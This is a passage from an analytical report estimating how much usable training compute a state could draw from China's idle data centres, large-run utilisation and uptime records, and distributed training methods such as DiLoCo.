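The most influential figure for idle capacity is the 20% to 30% utilisation that four unnamed people gave Reuters in July 2025. The article does not define utilisation. If only a quarter of the chips were running jobs, a state could take the other three-quarters without displacing anyone. If the chips were busy but reached only a quarter of their peak speed, few would be free to take. The centres would then be poorly run but not empty, since CAICT considers 40% to 50% of peak speed good for a training cluster.

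A second figure, "less than 5%", measures how busy the central processors were in servers that organisations own privately, not the use of AI chips. It comes from a report by the State Information Centre, a body under China's state planning agency. The *South China Morning Post* used it in an October 2024 article on the glut of AI data centres, republished as The Star's *Tech war* (2024), where readers could easily mistake it for the share of AI chips in use.

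A third measure is the share of a data centre's racks that hold equipment. In September 2026, UDN reported CAICT's finding that this share exceeded 75% in only seven provinces. An empty rack contains no chips, so a low share suggests spare space and probably spare power. Using it to discount a stock of chips would subtract chips that nobody had installed.

Some centres are busy. CAICT reports utilisation above 80% since January 2023 at a centre in Ningbo, and a "fill rate" above 80% within three months of opening at one in Lichuan, a small city in Hubei. These are showcase examples. CAICT gives no average, but it finds that use varies widely and that centres run by local state companies have the most room to improve.

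The Reuters figure covered local government-backed centres, so it is weak support for ChinaTalk's assumption that only 20% of all China's chips are in use. It is also old. China's total computing power more than tripled between June 2025 and September 2026, to 2,592 exaflops, according to UDN's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026). Demand has also grown, which Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* attributes to AI agents, quoting an official statistic of several hundred trillion tokens a day. No one seems to have published a newer utilisation figure for the state-backed centres.

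### Why customers stayed away

Many centres are far from their users, which slows responses. The largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where wind and solar farms produce more power than the grid can absorb, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The government wanted delays of no more than 20 milliseconds by 2025, but a project manager told Reuters that many western sites had missed this target. CAICT says that the main hubs can mostly reach each other within that time. Both reports can be true, because smaller sites around a hub may have slower connections than the hub itself.

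A remote site with cheap power would suit a state training project quite well, because a training run does not have to answer users. Weak demand would not matter either if the state became the customer. Local governments and investors built the centres expecting state bodies to buy the computing time, without checking how much those bodies needed. According to Sixth Tone, the centres suited AI as it was before DeepSeek, though operators could refit them for new services. More than 100 projects were cancelled in the 18 months to mid-2025, compared with 11 in 2023. The state planner has since barred local governments from small projects.

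Small clusters would remain a problem. CAICT thinks that training a model with 100 billion or more parameters from scratch takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips. It recommends centres with around 100 petaFLOPS for running finished models, or for adapting models with up to tens of billions of parameters to a particular industry. At 40% of peak speed, a 100-petaFLOPS centre would need 30 years to perform the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

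The mixture of chips is another lasting difficulty. Some centres have Nvidia chips and others have Huawei's Ascend chips, which need different software. Chinese chips can be hard to use even when a centre has only one type. Shi Tianhui, co-founder of a Chinese AI software company, said in UDN's *陸官方力推算力網 市場訂單爆發、客戶買單意願高* that many customers had bought domestic machines and could not run them efficiently. Skilled engineers can recover some of the loss. According to CAICT, each Ascend chip in Guangdong produced 2.5 to 4.3 times as much output after China Telecom's engineers tuned DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model for it. But that gain came from running a finished model, not training one, and few local centres are likely to have such skilled engineers.

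The state also has some large sites. China Mobile runs a cluster in Harbin rated at 6.93 exaflops, or about 7,000 H100e. A 60,000-chip cluster for scientific AI opened at a national computing node in Zhengzhou in April 2026, according to China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026). China had 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips each by the end of September, according to Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*, though private companies own some of them. A state project would probably start with the largest state-owned sites and ignore most of the small ones.

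### The national computing network

The Chinese government plans to use the idle capacity by connecting the centres and selling their computing time through a common system. In 2025 the industry ministry was working with the three state telecoms companies on a national cloud service, and an official told a conference that users would not need to know which chips they were using. The government's action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, set a deadline of 2026 for connecting the leading providers' public computing resources and 2028 for connecting nearly all public computing in the country.

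Two agencies now run separate platforms. The National Data Administration's trial platform monitored 1,129 facilities at the end of 2025 and could assign work to 110,000 petaFLOPS of compute, or 7% of the national total. Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the platform monitored 1.45 million petaFLOPS and more than 20 scheduling organisations had joined. Yicai gives no newer figure for the compute it can assign, and the platform is still officially a trial.

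The industry ministry's platform had gathered 362 exaflops (about 366,000 H100e) by the end of September, 14% of the national total. A regional branch opened in Hubei in November. The announcement doesn't specify how much of this capacity is free, or whether the ministry can direct it without the owners' agreement. The two platforms may also list some of the same chips, so adding their totals could count those chips twice.

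So far, the local platforms mostly match customers with providers. By late 2025 the one in Wuxi had served 17 companies and handled sales of 24 million yuan, about $3 million. A platform like this can put idle chips to use by sending separate jobs to separate centres, but that doesn't make the centres work as one large cluster. It may help a state project more by showing planners which centres are idle.

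### Easy to divert, hard to run well

Analysts could easily get a wrong estimate by combining one group of chips' diversion fraction with another group's utilisation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Beijing could divert 80% of the chips in state-owned centres but sustain only 15% of their peak speed over several months, and could divert 25% of private companies' chips and run those at 35%. The state chips would deliver 12% of their group's total theoretical output, and the private chips about 9% of theirs. Multiplying the 80% by the 35% would give 28%, more than double the correct figure for either group.

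The low utilisation in this example comes from poor software, faults and slow connections. The 20% to 30% that Reuters reported may be due to a shortage of customers instead, so it can't be used to estimate the project's occupancy.

The small centres could also run some of the private companies' chatbots and other services, freeing better Nvidia chips for training. CAICT considers small centres suitable for this work, and according to an official forecast quoted by Interfax, running trained models will take 85% of China's AI compute by 2030. But private companies would own the chips used for training, so the government would need their cooperation or would have to order them to provide computing time.

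| Factor | China's state-backed data centres |
|---|---|
| Stock | State-owned total not estimated; 1.9 million H100e nationally in March 2026, and 366,000 H100e on the industry ministry's platform in September 2026 |
| Diversion fraction | Not estimated |
| Sustained utilisation | Not estimated for a state project; 20% to 30% reported for existing use in mid-2025, on an undefined measure |
| Distributed-training efficiency | Not estimated |

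## How steadily large training runs use their chips

Even chips that run without interruption work far below their rated speed during training. In the training runs with the fullest records, chips delivered between about 14% and 37% of their peak output over the whole run.

### Meta's record from Llama 3.1

The most detailed public record of a large run is still Meta's paper on Llama 3.1 405B, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). FLOP utilisation, measured against the chips' 16-bit peak, was 43% with 8,192 H100s. With 16,384 it fell to 41%, because Meta kept the amount of text per step the same and each group of chips had less to do. It fell further, to 38%, when the training texts grew to 131,072 tokens.

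During a 54-day stretch the run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for maintenance or changes to the setup. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of these. GPU faults were the largest group. Meta's counts for them add up to 268, or 64% of the unexpected stops, though its printed percentages add up to only 59%, apparently because one is wrong. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and engineers had to step in only three times.

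Training still moved forward more than 90% of the time. It stopped every 2.8 hours on average, so the average stop took at most about 17 minutes, including the time the chips spent repeating work. Multiplying the FLOP utilisation of 41% by an uptime of 90% gives a sustained utilisation of about 37%, if the chips always had a job to run.

### Why a busy chip falls short of its peak

Developers calculate FLOP utilisation from the number of tokens a run processes per second and the FLOP each token needs. Data-centre operators often quote a different figure, the share of time a chip is doing anything. This figure can stay high while useful work drops, according to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026), because a chip waiting for data from its memory still counts as busy. Chips that an operator reports as 95% utilised may therefore be training a model very slowly.

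Some of the loss appears even in tiny clusters. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports training a family of Romanian language models on just four H100s, with utilisation of about 48% to 52% for the mid-sized models. The largest and smallest models did worse, the smallest because the chips spent much of each step on fixed overhead such as launching calculations and synchronising.

Large models also lose some chip capacity to communication between chips. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters does not fit on one chip, so engineers spread its layers over many chips, each of which passes its results to the next. Chips late in the sequence are idle when a batch starts, and chips early in the sequence are idle when it ends. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports step times for DeepSeek's run on 2,048 H800s, an export version of the H100 with slower links between chips. A step took 19.9 seconds,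 and this waiting accounted for 2.1 of them. DeepSeek also reserved up to 20 of each chip's processor blocks for communication, which left fewer for training.

The position of a job's chips within a cluster also affects its speed. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), assigning servers at random in a 512-chip cluster can make a job two to three times slower, because its traffic congests the network. Interference from other users also slows training. In one measurement that *TrainMover* (2024) cites, background tasks and network faults slowed training by 35% on average. Poor placement and interference would both be common in a project that borrowed chip time from data centres with other customers.

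Chips also sit idle when others take longer to finish their work. Meta found that a single slow chip could hold back thousands, and that the whole run lost 1% to 2% of its speed in the midday heat. Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. If the most heavily used experts are on the same chips, those chips have more work and the rest wait for them to finish.

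### Faults, checkpoints and restarts

One failed chip usually stops the whole run and forces it to repeat the work since the last checkpoint. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the repeated work, but each save sends a burst of data to storage and can pause the chips.

With good engineering, training runs at moderate scale lose little time to interruptions. A recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips achieved 95% to 97% uptime (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, 2026). Google reached 97% with Gemini 1.0 and 93% with Gemini 2.5, which ran on several groups of 8,960 chips (*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, 2026). ByteDance maintained 97% for three months on 9,600 chips (*The Ghost in the Datacenter*, 2026). The same source lists 38,236 failures in those months, but most of them must have hit other jobs, because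 a single job with that many would have failed every three and a half minutes.

Larger clusters fail more often and take longer to restart. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 chips would have a failure every 18 minutes and need 10 minutes to recover from each. That would leave 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44% uptime. They address this by dividing the chips into groups that each train a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts and the others keep training, which cuts the delay to 3 minutes and raises uptime to 80%.

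The 44% figure depends on a pessimistic failure rate. Meta's 32,000-chip job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At that rate, a job on 100,000 chips in eight-chip servers would fail about every 50 minutes, and even the old restart method would give 80% uptime. The newer clusters may have been less reliable, or other faults may appear only at that size.

Some faults corrupt a run's arithmetic without stopping it. Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by such faults to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. A team without the right diagnostic tools might not notice the problem until the model had deteriorated.

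New hardware is less reliable than mature hardware. Llama 3.1 had about 0.5 interruptions a day for every 1,000 chips, and Meta's later job had about 0.3. *SIGMA* (2025) reports 5.5 disruptions a day on a cluster of just over 1,600 newly released accelerators, or about 3.4 per 1,000. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, describes an earlier run that lost 56% of its time to failures.

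### Runs of 2025 and 2026

Several recent runs have been less efficient than Llama 3.1's. The best documented is the training of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that uses 23.4 billion parameters per token. Its American developer, Reflection AI, describes the training in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The main run took 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia B300 chips. FLOP utilisation was 21% when the run was going smoothly but averaged 18%, because speed recovered only gradually after each restart.

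The run made progress for 77% of those 21.9 days. Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days, which counts as lost occupancy, so uptime in the remaining 20.2 days was about 83%. The job recovered from interruptions 103 times, and the median recovery took less than 10 minutes. But the lost time averages about 47 minutes per interruption, so repeated work and a few long outages must have taken more time than the typical restart. Several power failures took down Reflection's entire fleet. Productive time rose to 92% in the last fifth of the run, after engineers installed a batch of fixes.

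Multiplying 18% by 77% gives a sustained utilisation of about 14%. We can roughly check this using Beam's size and the 23.8 trillion tokens it was trained on. Its training took about 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about 13% of what the chips could have done at peak speed in 21.9 days.

These low percentages partly reflect a faster chip. Reflection rates the B300 at 2,250 trillion FLOP per second, so 18% is about 400 trillion. Meta got the same 400 trillion out of each H100, and DeepSeek got between 385 and 432 trillion out of each H800. The chips in Beam's cluster were rated more than twice as fast but each did no more useful work. The model's design probably explains much of this, because mixture-of-experts models need more communication for each calculation. A stock of Blackwell chips may still be less useful for such training than its H100e total would imply.

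*Apertus* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model that a public supercomputing centre in Switzerland trained, which makes it a useful comparison for a state project. The run used 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and about 6 million hours of chip time, not counting failures and other overheads. If each chip had the H100's peak speed, FLOP utilisation was about 31%. The developers think repeating the run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, including overheads, which implies a sustained utilisation of 21%.

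Other developers have had similar difficulties. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes an Italian model, reports average FLOP utilisation of 21% in the main run and 31% in the best stretches. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes problems training a 102-billion-parameter model on 60 servers of B200s. When the engineers expanded from 16 servers to 60, throughput (apparently per chip) fell by 22% until they retuned the software. At one point the job took more than eight hours to load its data and start.

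DeepSeek trained V3 partly in 8-bit arithmetic but calculated its chip utilisation against the 16-bit peak. The result is 43.7% if the count of operations includes comparisons between tokens that the model does not need, and 38.9% if it leaves them out. Against the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, utilisation is about 19% to 22%. In DeepSeek's test models, 8-bit training reduced accuracy by less than 0.25%, but keeping the errors that small required extra data movement, which slowed the chips.

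Developers of 4-bit training use the same convention. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides the work by the 16-bit peak, so a higher percentage means faster training but not necessarily busier 4-bit circuits.

**Reinforcement learning.** After the main run, developers now often have a model attempt millions of tasks, score the attempts and adjust the model towards the ones that succeeded. Many of the chips are then running the model rather than training it. Reflection used 10,500 Blackwell chips for four weeks and generated over 100 million attempts. It gives no FLOP utilisation for this stage, but notes that training speed depends on how quickly finished attempts arrive. The Italian team measured utilisation well below 10% in its later stages, because generating text one token at a time leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

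A forecaster who applies 40% to a project's whole budget will therefore overstate the FLOP in this part of it. But reinforcement learning would suit a pool of mismatched chips better than the main run would, because the servers that generate attempts do not have to stay synchronized. Reflection could replace a failed server while the others continued. H20s, for example, could generate attempts.

### Training on Huawei's Ascend chips

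*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei trained a 718-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Huawei's engineers started at 18.9% FLOP utilisation on about 4,000 chips and raised it to 30.0%. They did this by storing fewer intermediate results, overlapping communication with calculation, keeping the servers' CPUs from delaying the Ascends, and merging small operations into larger ones. They also cut the share of time lost to waiting between pipeline stages from 19% to 10.5%, and moved experts between chips during the run to even out the load.

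The 30% figure may not be comparable with those for Nvidia chips. The model processed 1.46 million tokens per second and used 39 billion parameters per token, which comes to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP per second by the usual shortcut of six FLOP per parameter per token. The report's simulations concern the Ascend 910B, whose 16-bit peak is 376 trillion FLOP per second. Six thousand of them could do 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP per second, which would put utilization at 15%. The shortcut leaves out some calculations, but it gives 35% for DeepSeek-V3, not far below DeepSeek's own figures. Huawei may have counted more operations per token or assumed a lower peak. On a common basis, the Ascend run could have been about half as efficient as DeepSeek's.

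A later project shows how much utilisation depends on tuning. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute continued the training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910Cs. The open-source recipe reached 11.67% utilisation. Communication took up 52% of the chips' working time, and the arithmetic units were mostly idle during one of the model's main operations while the chips moved small pieces of data. Heavy tuning raised utilisation to 34.22%.

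An AI agent that the team built to rewrite code for the Ascend did part of that tuning. If such tools work elsewhere, a state would need fewer of the scarce engineers who know these chips. But the team only continued training a finished model, which is weak evidence about a months-long run from scratch on tens of thousands of chips.

There seem to be no published fault rates or uptime figures for large Ascend runs. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, noted that developers often complained of crashes and poor documentation in Huawei's software, and that Huawei sent teams of engineers to its main customers to help adapt their code. They also described the supply of Chinese chips as high in defects. These problems suggest more interruptions than on Nvidia chips, but not how many more.

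### What the latest Chinese models use

When Blablová and Rahman wrote in July 2025, Huawei had disclosed training runs on only several thousand Ascend chips. In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0 and said it had trained the model from scratch on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, according to Reuters' *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on over 35 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. Meituan did not name the chipmaker, but Udinmwen (2026) attributes the chips to Huawei in *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks*.

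LongCat-2.0 shows that Chinese chips can train a very large model, but not how efficiently, because the announcement included neither the length of the run nor its utilisation. A cluster of that size could have reached the same result at 10% of peak speed or at 30%.

Most leading Chinese developers still appear to rely on Nvidia for training. In November 2026, an analyst at the research firm Omdia told AFP that they were using Nvidia's most advanced chips, and another analyst said that training on Chinese chips usually took more time and engineering (The Korea Times). Published models from DeepSeek and Moonshot also show traces of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that Huawei's engineer at a MiniMax event in December spoke about running MiniMax's models rather than training them. MiniMax's founder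 gave the company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power.

DeepSeek may be the next large test. It has used Ascend chips mostly to run its models, but it reportedly plans to train its V5 model on them (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) identifies the chip as the newer Ascend 950. DeepSeek and Huawei have also developed programming tools and a linked system of 128 Ascend 950s, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026).

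### Does the 40% assumption hold?

Forecasts of a state takeover often assume that chips reach 40% of their peak performance. That matches the figure for Llama 3.1, which other papers have used directly. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), for example, uses Meta's range of 38% to 43% to convert FLOP into chip-hours. This conversion leaves out faults and time when chips have no job to run.

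| Run | Chips | FLOP utilisation | Uptime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 16,384 H100s | 38% to 43% | Over 90% |
| MegaScale (ByteDance) | 12,288 Nvidia GPUs | 55% | Not given |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 39% to 44% | Not given |
| Apertus | 4,096 H100-class chips | About 31% | About 68%, implied |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | 6,144 B300s | 18% | About 83% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei) | About 6,000 Ascends | 30%, perhaps less | Not given |
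| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, continued training | Ascend 910Cs | 12% to 34% | Not given |

In a well-run cluster of a single chip type, downtime lowers the assumed 40% utilization only slightly, to 38% at 95% uptime. The 40% assumption looks weaker for current chips and models, since four of the seven runs fall below it. Berg and Ho double it for 8-bit arithmetic, to 80% of the 16-bit peak, which is about twice what DeepSeek achieved with an 8-bit method.

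A state with a mixed pool of chips would have further losses. Engineers can combine different makes in principle, and *HAPMoE* (2026) describes tests on clusters that include Nvidia H800s, AMD MI300Xs and Ascend 910Bs. But each make has its own faults. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta added AMD chips to a fleet that had been all Nvidia. Meta more than halved the AMD chips' failure rate from its peak, but only after tracking down several kinds of fault that appeared at large scale. It did this with the manufacturers' support and one of the industry's most experienced teams.

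Second-hand chips may also lack features that new software relies on. *Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* (2026) describes an attempt to run a DeepSeek model on the A800, an export version of the A100. Neither chip supports 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so the software converted the numbers to a larger format and ran out of memory. An AI agent fixed the problem by rewriting the operation, but a pool of chips from several generations would need many such repairs.

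For these reasons, 40% is close to an upper limit for a state project with pooled chips. Two clusters, each rated at 32,000 H100e and run for 100 days, illustrate the difference. One has 32,000 H100s with full support. The other has 16,000 H100s and 6,400 B200s, which are worth 2.5 H100s each.

The mixed cluster would deliver 70% of its rated capacity if every chip got an equal share of the work, and 100% if the work were divided exactly in proportion to each chip's speed. The calculation assumes 85%.

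| Factor | Well-run cluster | Pooled, mixed cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Peak output in 100 days | 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Occupancy | 0.95, assumed | 0.90, assumed |
| Uptime | 0.95, measured in Meta's 32,000-chip job | 0.83, derived from Beam's records; assumed to apply |
| FLOP utilisation | 0.41, measured in Llama 3.1 | 0.31, derived from Apertus; assumed to apply |
| Balance between chip types | 1 | 0.85, assumed |
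| Sustained utilisation | 37% | 20% |
| Usable training compute | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP |

The pooled cluster does a little more than half as much useful work, and applying 40% to it would overstate its output by a factor of two. The 20% estimate could easily be wrong. Using Beam's FLOP utilisation of 18% would lower it to 11%. Beam's uptime may also be too high to assume for unsupported chips, since Reflection's suppliers repaired many of the faults. But a team that spent months tuning could do better, as the Ascend projects did.

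Without the allowance for mixed chips, sustained utilisation is about 23%, which applies to the 100,000 H100e in the middle estimate of China's smuggled stock. If all these chips were on one site, they would produce about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, or half the compute used for Grok 3.

| Factor | Long training runs |
|---|---|
| Stock | Not estimated |
| Diversion fraction | Not estimated |
| Sustained utilisation | 37% for Llama 3.1, 21% for Apertus and 14% for Beam; reasoned guess of 20% for a pooled, mixed cluster, with a range of about 10% to 35% |
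| Distributed-training efficiency | Not estimated |

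## Training spread over many sites

The estimate of 2 × 10^26 FLOP for China's smuggled chips assumes they are all at one site. A state that could not gather its chips, or preferred not to, would have to train one model across several sites. The compute wasted would depend on the speed of the links between the sites and on how many copies of the model they trained. A few large data centres with dedicated fibre between them might waste about 5% of their compute. Hundreds of small sites on ordinary internet connections might waste 80% to 95%, but that is a guess, because nobody has tried it on a large scale.

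### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The simplest way to divide a run is to give each group of chips a full copy of the model and its own share of the text. In each step, every group computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how to adjust the model to predict its text better. The groups average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, which keeps the copies identical. No group can begin the next step until the averaging is complete.

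A gradient is as large as the model, and the usual averaging method sends about twice that amount over each group's link. This is quick inside a data centre, where *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) puts the speed at hundreds of gigabytes per second between chips in one server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers. A home connection uploads perhaps 60 megabits per second, which is over a thousand times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 at that speed would take around 5,000 years, because each of the run's roughly 235,000 gradient exchanges would take about eight days.

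Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated the link speeds that larger runs need. For Llama 3.1 405B, they assumed one step takes 26 seconds. Ordinary training would need links of about 324 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, and about 127 gigabits per second to keep them computing half the time. A business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second is far too slow for either, but dedicated fibre is fast enough.

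### How DiLoCo works

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in which each site trains by itself for a while before the sites combine their results. One round has six steps:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own text for a fixed number of steps, often between 30 and 100, without contacting the others.
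3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is its change for the round.
4. The sites compress their changes and send them to each other or to a central server.
5. The sites or the server average the changes and apply the average to the model that everyone started with. This "outer" update usually has momentum, which means that it continues partly in the direction of earlier rounds.
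6. Every site replaces its copy with the new shared model and begins again.

If θ is the shared model at the start of a round and θ_m is site m's copy at the end, the site's change is Δ_m = θ − θ_m. The average change across M sites is Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_M) / M. Without momentum, the new shared model is θ − r × Δ, where r sets the size of the outer update.

Exchanging changes every 30 steps cuts the traffic 30-fold, and compression cuts it much further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each site divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block, rounded to 2 bits. Each number also needs 12 bits to mark its position, so a block takes 896 bits, 146 times less than the 131,072 it would take in 32-bit precision. The site keeps what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's changes. Together, the two methods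 cut traffic about 4,400-fold compared with sending full gradients at every step.

The copies drift apart while the sites work separately, so averaging them gives a worse model than training a single copy on all of the text would. The chips do the same amount of arithmetic as before, but the project needs more of it to reach the same quality, which lowers its distributed-training efficiency.

### What the experiments found

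In the most systematic tests, Charles and colleagues trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using one, two, four and eight copies of each model, and compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. They then trained models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters with up to four copies, using settings predicted from the smaller models.

A single copy of the model trained with DiLoCo's outer update did slightly better than ordinary training in nearly every test. A project with one site could also use this update, so the fairest way to measure the harm from distribution is to compare several copies with one. Using eight copies instead of one raised the loss by 3.3% for a model with 90 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 2.4 billion.

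Those gaps in loss are larger in terms of compute than they look, because loss falls very slowly as compute rises. In the fit by Charles and colleagues for ordinary training, loss is proportional to model size to the power −0.095. They train bigger models on proportionally more text, so compute grows with the square of model size, and loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.048. On that basis, eight copies need nearly twice as much compute as one copy to reach the same loss at 90 million parameters, but about 36% more at 2.4 billion. Four copies need about 11% more at 10 billion parameters.

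Charles and colleagues also found that the best total amount of text per step, across all copies of the model, grew with roughly the cube root of the number of copies. Doubling the copies doubles the chips but raises that amount by only about a quarter, which suggests that each new site will add less than the one before it.

**Decoupled DiLoCo.** In the original DiLoCo, the sites still wait for each other at the end of each round. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that wait. Each group of chips, called a learner, sends pieces of its copy of the model to a central server and keeps training. The server combines whatever pieces arrive within a short window, so a failed learner does not stop the others. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text.

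With eight learners, the method matched ordinary training on test scores for conventional models of up to 9 billion parameters and for mixture-of-experts models that use up to 3.8 billion parameters per token. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training. The difference is small enough to be noise, though average test scores are less sensitive than loss.

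Douillard and colleagues also simulated hardware faults. With 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, eight learners spent 88% of the time on useful work, compared with 58% for an ordinary run that can continue on fewer chips after a fault. With 150,000 chips, the figures were 98% and 88%. A state would gain less, because they assumed a failure rate about ten times what Meta recorded on its 32,000-chip job.

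The same method could help a state with mixed chips. In a test with two generations of Google's TPUs, the slowest learners ran about 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers added further random delays. When the server waited for every learner, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. Without the wait, they worked all the time and the test scores stayed about the same. The model had only 2 billion parameters, but the result suggests that a project could give each site one type of chip without slowing the fast chips to the pace of the slow ones. An analyst who assumes this should not also lower the compute estimate for imbalance between chip types.

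The largest run over the internet so far, Covenant-72B, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with at least eight B200s could take part. An average of 16.9 participants, and at most 20, contributed to each round. Each round had 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. An earlier run, INTELLECT-1, trained a 10-billion-parameter model with weaker compression, and its chips were computing about 82% of the time.

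The link speeds stated in the report on Covenant-72B seem too low for its 94.5% result. With its compression settings, each participant's update is about 2 gigabytes, and every participant downloads the updates of all the others. With 20 participants, each downloads 38 gigabytes per round. The download alone would take ten minutes at the stated 500 megabits per second, but about 76 seconds at 500 megabytes per second, so the report may give megabits where it should give megabytes. If so, the links were about eight times faster than stated.

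The effect on quality is harder to judge, because nobody trained the same model on a single site. Lidin and colleagues compared theirs with two models of similar size that other developers trained in ordinary data centres. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 and Llama 2 scored 84.3. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and training data have improved since, so the comparison could hide a sizeable loss from distribution. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are not fully controlled.

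Covenant-72B also wasted work in a way that a state could avoid. An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, but the system used updates from only 16.9 of them (69%), partly to keep out poor or dishonest submissions. A government that ran all the sites itself would not need such a strict filter.

Avraham and colleagues divided the model itself among the participants, so that each held only some of its layers. No site needed enough memory for a full copy, but the participants had to exchange intermediate results constantly, which the researchers compressed about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. The run processed 63% as much text per unit of pooled computing power as a single cluster of H100s, and the model's loss stayed close to that of a reference run. The 63%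 already includes time that the chips spent waiting, so applying a separate discount for sustained utilisation would count some of that time twice.

*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a less successful test of DiLoCo on three supercomputers. Communication took only 6% of the time, because the sites exchanged changes once every 1,000 steps. But the final model's perplexity, another measure of prediction error, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained at one facility. Although DiLoCo does worst on small models like this one, the test shows that a run can keep its chips busy while wasting much of their work.

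### Rahman's efficiency model

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, used results like these to build a simulator for much larger runs. Its formula multiplies several shares, each between 0 and 1:

combined efficiency = averaging × compression × divergence × activations × model size

- **Averaging** covers the loss from combining copies only occasionally. For H steps between rounds it is 1 − α × log10(H), where α is smaller for larger models. With 250 billion parameters α is about 0.05, so a 50-step interval gives 0.91.
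- **Compression** covers the information lost when sites shrink their changes. Rahman sets it at 0.99, based on Covenant-72B.
- **Divergence** covers the loss from averaging copies that have learned from different text. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and accounts for most of the total loss in the majority of cases.
- **Activations** applies only when several sites share one copy of the model. They then have to compress the intermediate results (activations) that pass between its layers. Otherwise this factor is 1.
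- **Model size** covers the loss from training too small a model for the compute available.

The last factor depends on the Chinchilla rule, a finding named after a DeepMind model. For any amount of training compute, the best balance between model size and amount of text is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Small sites don't have enough memory for a large model, so a project with many of them may have to train a small model on far more text than is ideal. The extra text improves the model less and less.

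Rahman's cases assume very small sites, each with the computing power of at most 16 H100s, links of 100 megabits per second, and runs of up to 740 days. The first column below gives the compute of the ordinary run each case is meant to match, before the penalty for model size. The first share combines the other four factors.

| Run to match | Share left after distribution losses | Share left after model-size penalty | Combined efficiency | Hardware cost |
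|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.78 | $1.6 million |
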